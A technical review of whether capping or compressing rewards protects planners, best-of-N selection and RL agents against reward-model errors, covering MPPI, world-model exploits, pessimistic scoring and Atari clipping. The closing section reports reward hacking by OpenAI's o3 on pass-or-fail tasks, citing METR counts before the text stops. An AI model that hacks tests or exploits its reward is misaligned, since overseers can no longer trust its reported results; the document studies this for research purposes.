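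The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps the few highest-scoring plans (the elites), refits the mean and spread of its sampling distribution to them, and usually repeats this several times before acting. Okada and Taniguchi (2019), in *Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that CEM and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) both compute weighted averages of plans. MPPI's weights grow exponentially with the score, whereas CEM gives equal weight to every plan above a threshold and no weight to the rest.

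MPPI uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β and the sampled plans in place of the reference policy. The earlier results about bounded rewards therefore apply to MPPI, but not to CEM.

### Where a bound takes effect

If plan scores have range R, no plan can get more than exp(R/λ) times the weight of another. Suppose 255 ordinary plans score 0.5, and a flaw in the reward model gives one bad plan a score of 10,000. Without a cap, MPPI carries out the bad plan almost exactly. If scores are capped at 1, the bad plan gets 1% of the weight at λ = 0.5, 37% at λ = 0.1 and practically all of it at λ = 0.01.

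A cap protects a planner less than it protects a language model whose reference policy produces an exploit once in a million responses. Once the planner has drawn a bad plan, that plan is one of 256 candidates, and it gets more than half of the weight if the cap is more than 5.5λ above ordinary scores. The corresponding threshold for the language model's exploit is 13.8β.

To limit how much more weight MPPI gives one plan than another, a designer has to bound the cost before taking the exponential. Wagener and colleagues describe planners that turn a cost of any size into a utility between 0 and 1, and MPPI's exp(−C/λ) fits that description if costs are never negative. But MPPI divides each utility by the total over all plans, so the relative weights depend only on the ratios between utilities, and limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't limit those ratios. With λ = 1, plans with costs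 of 10 and 20 have utilities of about 0.00005 and 0.000000002, so the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second.

CEM, like best-of-N, uses only the ranking of plans, so applying a strictly increasing function to the total score doesn't change which plans it selects. A hard cap can change the selection by creating ties. If CEM keeps 30 elites and 60 plans reach the cap, it needs another way to choose among those 60. Choosing at random stops the search from favouring the most overrated plans among them, but also from favouring the best ones.

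Applying the function to each step's reward before adding them up can change how the plans rank. The table compares a steady plan, with step rewards of 2, 2 and 2, with an uneven plan, with step rewards of 0, 0 and 9.

| Score | Steady plan | Uneven plan | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 9 | Uneven |
| Sigmoid of the sum | 0.9975 | 0.9999 | Uneven |
| Sum of the steps' sigmoids | 2.64 | 2.00 | Steady |
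| Sum of steps capped at 3 | 6 | 3 | Steady |

Bounding the reward at each step helps if the 9 is an error in the reward model, but if the 9 is the reward for completing the robot's task, the bound makes the planner prefer a plan that never completes it.

The order of operations also matters for uncertain plans. Suppose a plan scores 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. If MPPI with λ = 1 takes the exponential of each outcome before averaging, the plan gets the same weight as one certain to score 9.3. Capping each outcome at 5 reduces this equivalent score to 4.3. Okada and Taniguchi got better results in their experiments by averaging the outcomes first. They attribute the improvement to avoiding uncertain plans. PILCO's saturating cost, by contrast, sometimes favours uncertain plans.

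### Harder search, lower returns

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when MPPI searches against a reward model trained on preferences. In the main experiments, they used the true simulator to predict each plan's outcome, to separate errors in the reward model from errors in the dynamics. They also ran the same planner with the true reward, which they call a perfect scorer.

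The planner generated 256 noisy variations of a 20-step plan from a cloned policy, a network trained to copy recorded behaviour. The tasks included two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and several robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and sliding a plate. Crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each walker and agreed with the true ranking on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. For the arm tasks, a deliberately noisy program labelled up to 2,000 pairs per task. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs without seeing the true returns.

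The table shows true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search uses λ = 0.01. Plate-slide and the first drawer column use 500 synthetic labels, and the second drawer column uses 300 labels from one person.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
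| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

Harder search against the learned scorer lowered the true return in every column. With human labels, the planner never opened the drawer, although the cloned policy opened it every time. The Hopper result is the least clear, because harder search also lowered the return with the perfect scorer, from 575 to 396. At low temperatures the robot usually fell before the end of the run, and a 20-step plan is too short for the planner to predict the fall.

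Planning against the reward model doesn't always go this badly. Hard search helped on the window-opening task at every number of labels. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also raised the drawer return to 948, slightly above the cloned policy's, but the plate-slide return still fell from 977 to 319.

Further tests make it unlikely that the simulator or the form of the scorer caused the problem. Harder search still lowered returns when the planner used a learned model of the dynamics. A scorer that took camera images as input matched held-out labels about as often as the original, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

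#### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The scorer trained on human drawer labels agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, the most of any scorer in the study, but was the worst one to plan with. Much of its poor planning performance seems to come from 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept the true order but left out the pairs the labeller could not decide, it never opened the drawer. The planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so it needs a scorer that orders close pairs correctly, which accuracy on easy pairs doesn't measure.

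Held-out clips also differ from the plans the planner considers. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels was 88% accurate on held-out clips, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of 0.08 per step on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

Hard search failed in two ways. With synthetic labels for the drawer task, the arm moved to a part of the workspace the data didn't cover, and the scorer's estimate of the whole run rose as the true return fell. On plate-slide, and with human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this second pattern as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that look good at the time but no longer do when it plans again.

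#### Would a bound have helped?

Bakshi and Bose did not test a bounded score. Their planner clips its actions but does not cap or squash the scores. The formulas suggest that a bound on its own would have changed little under hard search. At λ = 0.01, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies a plan's weight by about 22,000, so a cap would matter only if it made nearly all the competing plans tie.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used best-of-N to choose short action sequences from a policy that controls a robot from images and instructions. Each sequence's score was the average of a safety score clipped between −1 and 0 and a task score clipped between −1 and 1. They then deliberately added errors to the simulator that predicted each sequence's outcome.

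When the predicted object positions had noise of about 10 centimetres, raising N from 5 to 75 cut the rate of safe completion on a soda-can task from 50% to 10%. On a frying-pan task, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from just above zero to just below it. These scores were well below the maximum of 0.5, so the bound probably had little effect on which actions were chosen.

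Khattar and colleagues picked those tasks because they show the problem clearly. Across all 60 cases and three kinds of error, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. Sampling a candidate in proportion to exp(score/temperature), instead of taking the top score, raised safe completion by up to about 4 points at 75 candidates. The score was bounded throughout, so this improvement came from weaker selection.

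### When to stop searching

Bakshi and Bose also derived a rule for how hard to search. Let w be a plan's weight relative to its original share, so that w = 1 for every plan when the planner doesn't search. The distance that the planner moves is

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

which is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Spreading the weight equally over the best k of N plans gives s = √(N/k − 1), or about 16 for the single best of 256.

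Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the planner's proposals. An error that all the plans share doesn't affect the choice, so only the spread matters. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{gain in score} - \sigma s$$

and no tighter limit holds if all we know about the error is its spread. By the same inequality, the gain in score can't exceed s times the standard deviation of the scores. If the error's spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, and the safest option is not to search.

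Bakshi and Bose prove that, below that threshold, the best guarantee comes from weights of the form max(0, (J − c)/λ), where c is set so that the average weight is 1. These weights belong to a family in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (2021) that includes MPPI and CEM as special cases. As λ falls, the guaranteed gain rises until λs = σ and then falls. The planner can compute λ and s from its weights, so if it knows σ, it can stop lowering λ when λs = σ.

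The next table gives an example with σ = 0.6 and 256 plans whose scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| How the planner weights its plans | Distance s | Gain in score | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best half equally | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared weights with λs = σ | 1.4 | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| Best tenth equally | 3 | 1.75 | −0.05 |
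| Best plan only | 16 | 2.8 | −6.8 |

The last row is a worst case, in which the scorer's error falls almost entirely on the chosen plan. Here, a larger search can make the guarantee worse because, for normally distributed scores, the possible error on the chosen plan grows with √N, while the best score grows only roughly with √(log N).

#### Estimating the error

The obstacle in practice is that nobody knows σ. Bakshi and Bose tried estimating it from the disagreement among five scorers, but this was too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes. Their alternative is to have someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and record the share c that the scorer orders the same way. If scores and true returns are jointly normal, their correlation is

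$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

and the error's spread is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. Agreement on 80 pairs gives a correlation of about 0.81 and an error spread of about 0.59. Agreement on 50 or fewer tells the planner not to search at all.

When the true returns provided the ranking, the calibrated planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-slide tasks, including the drawer task with human labels. Its average returns were 840 and 852 for the drawer and 959 for plate-slide, far above those of ordinary hard search but below what the cloned policy achieved with no planner. With human labels the rule always turned the search off. On Hopper it scored 539, a little above the cloned policy, but on HalfCheetah it scored 357, below both the cloned policy and gentle search. These results therefore support the rule more as a way to avoid harm than as a way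 to gain from planning.

The source of the 100 rankings also matters. When they came from the person who had labelled the training data, the scorer appeared more reliable than it was, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Correcting for the many pairs that the first person had called ties had the same result.

The 100 rankings can also fail to reveal a rare but extreme error, because c depends on how often the scorer orders a pair wrongly, not on how large its errors are. Suppose true returns are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer is exact except that it overrates one of 256 plans, of average quality, by 50 points. This lowers c by less than half a percentage point on average, so the planner would rely on the scorer almost completely and carry out the overrated plan. A cap on the score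 would help only if good plans also reached it. With a cap at 2, about six good plans would tie with the overrated one, which would get about a seventh of the weight.

### Plans that exploit a world model

A planner can also exploit the model that predicts where its actions lead. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied latent world models, which predict numerical features of future images instead of the images themselves. The planner looks for actions whose predicted features are close to those of a goal image. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out.

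They ran CEM on each problem and carried out its plan after every iteration. On Wall, where the agent must move through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 iterations and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this share was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

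A cap on the reward would do little against these adversarial plans. The cost is a distance in feature space, so it can't fall below zero, and a perfect plan already reaches that limit. An adversarial plan gets nearly the same cost by making the model predict an ordinary success. On Wall, the predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 where 0.5 is chance.

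Limiting the actions to the range in the training data helped more, raising success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but it lowered success on two other tasks. Tian and colleagues got better results with what they call a round-trip check, which raised success on Wall to 76%. A small network estimates the total action in each block of five steps from the predicted states before and after it, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimate. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a similar problem in a planner that searched with a gradient instead of random samples, where extra optimisation mainly improved the predicted score.

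*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, a result that includes the earlier one about hackable rewards as a special case. It also derives a planning horizon within which the planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

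#### Learned costs on imagined states

Replacing the cost can help, but a learned cost may fail on states that only the world model has produced. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a task called TwoRoom, where the planner's cost was the squared distance between image features. This distance stops rising once the goal is about 80 units away and falls slightly beyond about 120, so the planner could lower its cost by moving away from a distant goal. It reached only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

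Singh replaced this cost with a network that predicts how many steps apart two images are, and success rose to 98%. The same approach worked much less well with another set of world-model weights, whose predicted states drifted further from real ones. On those weights, a network trained on real images made errors 74% larger on imagined states than on real ones. Adding imagined states to its training data cut this difference to 11%, but the planner still reached only 34% of the goals. With a simple linear estimate of position instead, it reached 70%.

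These results come from one simple environment with one training run per model, so the size of the difference may not carry over. They do show that a cost can be flat in two ways. A sigmoid of an accurate distance still ranks plans correctly, apart from rounding, but a learned cost that is flat at long range can misrank them because its errors can exceed the differences in cost between plans.

### Lowering doubtful scores

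Pessimistic scoring lowers each score by its estimated uncertainty before the planner chooses a candidate. A cap lowers high scores regardless of how reliable they are. The table compares the two methods on four hypothetical candidates.

| Candidate | Score | Uncertainty | Capped at 5 | Score minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Excellent | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar exploit | 12 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
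| Familiar-looking exploit | 12 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Pessimism, which lowers a candidate's score when its reward estimate is uncertain, rules out the unfamiliar exploit and still ranks the excellent candidate above the ordinary one. The cap makes the excellent candidate tie with both exploits. Pessimism can also lower doubtful scores that are already below the cap. But if the uncertainty estimate misses an exploit, that exploit keeps the highest score under pessimism, whereas the cap prevents it from beating an excellent candidate.

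Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) used a crude version of this defence in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*. Their reward was a network's estimated probability that an image showed a completed task, so it already lay between 0 and 1. The network wasn't always well calibrated, so they replaced estimates below a threshold with zero to reward only confident successes, though confident mistakes still received their full reward.

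In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they used its error as an estimate of uncertainty and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward model's score. On the GSM8K maths problems, best-of-512 sampling reached 71.5% accuracy with the ordinary score and 81.1% with the penalised score.

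Most of that improvement came from avoiding unusual responses. Picking the response with the smallest error, without using the reward model, reached 80.3%. On difficult reasoning problems outside the second network's training data, this method reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone. A penalty for unusual responses can therefore help most when the reward model is poor, but it gives no direct credit for a correct answer.

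A developer can also build pessimism into the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly selected responses with best-of-N, then trained the reward model to score them lower relative to a reference policy's responses while still fitting the recorded preferences. Fitting the preferences keeps the scores from falling so far that good responses are rejected too. The method raised the win rate of best-of-N summaries against human ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

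Pessimism has helped planners only when the uncertainty estimate detected the error that mattered. Bakshi and Bose subtracted the standard deviation of five scorers from their mean. This raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, but on plate-slide it did no better than a single scorer, and with human labels the drawer opened only once in 10 runs. Tian and colleagues found that a similar penalty raised success on Wall to 61%, a smaller gain than the round-trip check produced.

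New labels can reduce the scorer's error, while a penalty only discourages plans that the scorer might have misjudged. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 drawer labels on trajectories from the planner itself, hard search against a single scorer returned 834. Adding the pessimistic penalty raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

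## What caps cost in task performance

A cap lowers accurate high scores as well as inflated ones, so it can make an optimiser choose a worse plan. Suppose plan A always scores 5, while plan B scores 4 or 10 with equal probability. B has the higher average, 7 against 5, but a cap at 5 lowers B's average to 4.5, so the optimiser chooses A.

Suppose now that a score of 10 is genuine with probability p and otherwise comes from an outcome worth nothing. B's true average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10p = 2 + 5p, which is above 5 when p is above 0.6. The effect of the cap therefore depends on p, ranging from a loss of 2 points per choice if every 10 is genuine to a gain of 3 if none is.

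A higher cap discounts high scores less. With a cap c between 5 and 10, B's capped average is 2 + c/2, which equals its true average when c = 10p. A developer who knew p could therefore set the cap at 10p, the average true reward of outcomes that score 10. In practice, p is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt, whereas the cap is usually a single number.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The longest record of how caps can reduce task performance comes from Atari video games, where one action can earn a single point or more than a thousand. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the return from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Its prediction errors grow with the size of a game's scores, so a learning rate that suits one game may be far too large for another. To use one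 learning rate for all seven games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They warned that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. They kept the same limits in the better-known 2015 version of DQN.

If no rewards are negative, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the number of rewards it collects instead of their total. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but both count as 1 after clipping. In a one-throw version of bowling, knocking down one pin would earn the same reward as knocking down all ten.

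All of these rewards are the game's own score, which researchers also use to judge the agent. The Atari studies therefore measure how much a cap lowers task performance, but provide no evidence about how well it protects against errors in a reward.

#### Removing the clip

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the numbers the network predicts. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the target returns Y, and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same when converted back into points. This preserves the relative sizes of rewards, so a 1,600-point ghost is still worth 64 pellets.

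Pop-Art bounds the training targets but not the agent's goal. If each new return has weight w in the running statistics, no rescaled target can be larger than √((1 − w)/w), which is about 100 for w = 0.0001. This limits how much one unusually high score can disturb the network, but it doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to earn that score again.

The table shows some of the largest changes in score when van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art in Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. They took the clipped agent's scores from an earlier paper.

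| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, full rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

The agents also behaved differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more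 than a dozen or so seconds away, a problem that clipping happened to offset.

The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the median difference in Pop-Art's favour was 0.4% and the mean was 34%. Clipping therefore made little difference to the score in a typical game but lowered it greatly in a few.

Some differences in score have causes other than the changed goal. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored below random play even though it was training on the true score. Training on the true score can't explain a worse result on that score, so the agent's training must have failed in that game.

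*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) separated the two effects more clearly. They used the IMPALA system to train a single agent to play all 57 games, with and without clipping. The version with Pop-Art kept separate statistics for each game. The table shows median scores as a percentage of human performance.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Full rewards |
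|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

The agent learned almost nothing from unclipped rewards without Pop-Art, because the games with the largest scores dominated its updates. With Pop-Art, it performed almost as well on unclipped rewards as on clipped ones. Pop-Art also helped when rewards were clipped, because returns still vary with how often a game gives rewards and how well the agent plays.

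*Return-based Scaling* (2021) likewise reports a significantly higher mean score with clipping than with other ways of scaling rewards. It attributes this to the design of many Atari games, which happens to suit collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. The advantage may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

### Compressing rewards without a ceiling

A function can shrink large values without making them equal. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used

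$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\big) + 0.01z$$

which grows roughly like a square root at first and eventually in proportion to z. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used a logarithmic function called symlog in DreamerV3, an agent that learns by imagining the results of its actions:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\ln(|z|+1)$$

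| Raw value | Clipped | h | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.05 | 4.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 199 | 9.21 |

Pohlen and colleagues compress the predicted return rather than each reward. To compute a new training target, their algorithm converts the compressed prediction for the next state back into points, adds the latest reward and compresses the total. They prove that this method leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment is deterministic.

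Compression can still change the agent's choice when outcomes are uncertain, because the network averages compressed values. In the opening example, plan B is worth 1.85 after compression and plan A 1.50, so the agent still chooses B. But a 1% chance of 1,000 points, which averages 10, is worth only 0.41 after compression, so the agent would take a guaranteed 5 points instead. Compression therefore makes the agent cautious about rare, enormous rewards, while a cap at 5 makes it reject even plan B.

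The agent trained with compression beat an average human on 40 of 42 games, while earlier methods did so on at most 32. It averaged 211 points in Bowling, compared with a human average of 161. Human demonstrations and a more stable training method also contributed to these results. In tests on six games, the agent did significantly worse both when compression was removed and when Pop-Art replaced it. Pohlen and colleagues suspect that Pop-Art's statistics adapted too slowly to the high-scoring demonstrations the agent saw from the start.

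DreamerV3 avoids the distortion that arises when returns vary by chance. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, a network that learned the average symlog value and converted it back would predict about 31, although the true average is 500. DreamerV3's critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns, spaced more widely as they grow, and averages those returns in their original units. The spacing keeps updates manageable in size without changing the agent's goal. With these and other techniques, Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

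Methods that rescale returns instead of capping rewards show that stable training doesn't require a cap, at least when the reward is correct. But they don't give the protection a cap would. DreamerV3, for example, divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that rare outliers don't shrink all the others. If that gap is 2 and an exploit yields a return of 10,000, the training signal is about 5,000.

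Clipping is still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agent on rewards clipped to −1, 0 and 1, and reports the full game scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) objects that clipping hides part of the reward from the agent, because rewards of 1 and 1,000 become the same even when they come from very different situations.

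### Distinctions among the best responses

Capping a learned reward removes the differences in score between the highest-scoring responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model's accuracy on these responses determines how well it works for training.

Their theorem measures a response's true reward by the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats. The reward model may put responses in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let g(u) be the true reward of a response with a proxy reward of u. The best policy under a KL penalty then has an average true reward of

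$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

and its KL divergence is the same whatever mistakes the reward model makes. The exponential gives high scores nearly all the influence. At β = 0.1, the policy draws 63% of its responses from the top tenth of proxy scores and 0.008% from the bottom tenth. Reversing the order of the top tenth therefore does about 8,000 times as much damage as reversing the order of the bottom tenth.

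Zhang and colleagues computed how performance changes under several kinds of reward model error. If the model ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly, performance soon comes close to the best possible as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Ranking the top 40% correctly is enough for nearly optimal performance, however badly the model ranks the rest.

They did not study caps, but the same formula gives the effect of one. The next table compares the average true reward with and without a cap at the 90th percentile, which gives the top tenth of responses the same score.

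| The reward model's mistakes | β = 0.1, no cap | β = 0.1, cap | β = 0.01, no cap | β = 0.01, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.990 | 0.945 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.890 | 0.875 | 0.910 | 0.945 |
| Worst 1% of responses get the highest scores | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.368 | 0.864 |

With a perfect reward model, the cap lowers task performance by 0.025 at β = 0.1 and 0.045 at β = 0.01. It prevents a far larger loss if terrible responses get the top scores and the KL penalty is weak. But if the reward model only mixes up excellent responses with very good ones, the cap helps little at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.1 it does more harm than the mix-up, because it also weakens the incentive to reach the top tenth. The tail argument therefore supports a cap only where the highest scores are badly wrong, since capping scores that are roughly right removes the most useful information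 the reward model has.

The theorem assumes that the proxy reward depends only on the true reward, so two equally good responses always get the same score. It therefore doesn't cover common errors in the proxy, such as a preference for longer answers.

#### Better rubrics under the same ceiling

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument with rubric rewards. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared pairs of responses from other models and added criteria to tell them apart. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged the trained models against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

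In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rubric and GPT-4.1 prefer the same response. A tie counts as a mistake, so accuracy can be below 50%.

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
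| One pair from a better model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The best support for the argument comes from the two rubrics built from a single pair. The rubric from the better model's pair was more accurate on strong responses and less accurate on weak ones, and training on it gave higher win rates. The last two rows fit less well, since the rubric with the highest win rates was slightly less accurate on strong pairs. GPT-4.1 was also both the rubric writer and the judge, which could inflate the win rates, though scores on HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written criteria, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

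Every rubric in this experiment has a maximum score of 1, so the experiment can't show how much a bound reduces task performance. It does show that a developer can keep the bound and still distinguish between tied answers by refining the rubric. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging. In longer runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on the weaker rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer.

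### How well researchers have measured the costs

Caps can reduce task performance by changing which behaviour is best or by leaving too little signal to learn from. Choosing the cap also takes work, and a poor choice can cause either problem. The evidence on these drawbacks is uneven.

#### A changed optimum

The clearest measured examples of a cap changing what an agent tries to do come from the games Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot. For learned rewards, the evidence is mostly about how often a cap takes effect, not how much it reduces performance.

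*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied language-model agents that receive a reward for each step of progress, with large changes clipped. Across three kinds of task, clipping affected only 0.4 to 5.2% of turns. Even rare clipping can matter, because it stops gains and losses from cancelling. If each reward is clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3, an agent that makes progress in two steps of 0.25 and then loses it all at once gains 0.5 but loses only 0.3, so it could profit by repeating the cycle. In 57,600 training trajectories on a text-based household task, cycles occurred in 1.2 to 1.5% of trajectories, and excess credit from clipping was 1.1 to 1.4% of all positive credit. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. The developers do not claim that their clipped reward preserves the best policy or prevents agents from farming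 rewards.

#### A weaker learning signal

A hard cap removes the learning signal once all the responses being compared have reached it. Some GRPO runs sample eight responses per prompt. If each response has a 50% chance of reaching the cap, all eight reach it on only 0.4% of prompts. If the chance rises to 90%, all eight reach it on 43% of prompts, and at 99% on 92%. Training therefore slows most when the policy is already good.

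Few experiments measure this slowdown directly. In the closest result, from Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B ended slightly lower with a sigmoid reward than with raw scores. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) shows how badly very small rewards can affect learning. In a simple game called Catch, the A2C algorithm scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but only 0.008 when the researchers divided all rewards by 1,000, and Pop-Art did not help. When they multiplied the rewards by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. This experiment tests scale rather than saturation, but the flat part of a sigmoid also makes differences in reward very small.

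A cap can also improve the training signal. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) describes controllers for a two-link pendulum and a robot arm whose reward included a penalty for squared velocity. Performance collapsed when this penalty had a large weight, because rare high-speed moments dominated the critic's training. Capping only the velocity error at 4 restored much of the lost performance and did no harm at the smaller weights where training already worked. The rest of the reward stayed uncapped, so the controller could still distinguish good positions from better ones.

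#### The work of choosing a cap

A cap needs more tuning when its exact level matters more. The level mattered a great deal for Moskovitz and colleagues' thresholds, which took ten preliminary runs to find. It mattered less in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to solve school maths problems using a reward inferred from expert solutions.

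| Limits on the reward | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| None | 58% |

The researchers conclude that clipping was a secondary choice in their set-up, which also included a KL penalty and other measures to stabilise training. Results didn't improve or worsen steadily as the limits widened, and the widest finite limits did worst, so much of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs. A developer who tried each setting once and kept the best could easily be choosing by luck.

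## Exploits that survive a cap

A cap limits the reward an exploit can get, but it doesn't stop a model from learning an exploit that gets the same reward as doing the task properly and is easier to find. For example, language models learn to hack tests that give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, even though these tests can't produce extreme scores.

### Hacking pass-or-fail tests

Some of the best-documented cases come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two suites of software and AI research tasks and looked for runs in which it cheated. In one suite, HCAST, scores cannot exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail. The table gives METR's published counts.

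| Tasks | Runs with hacking | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST, all tasks | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |
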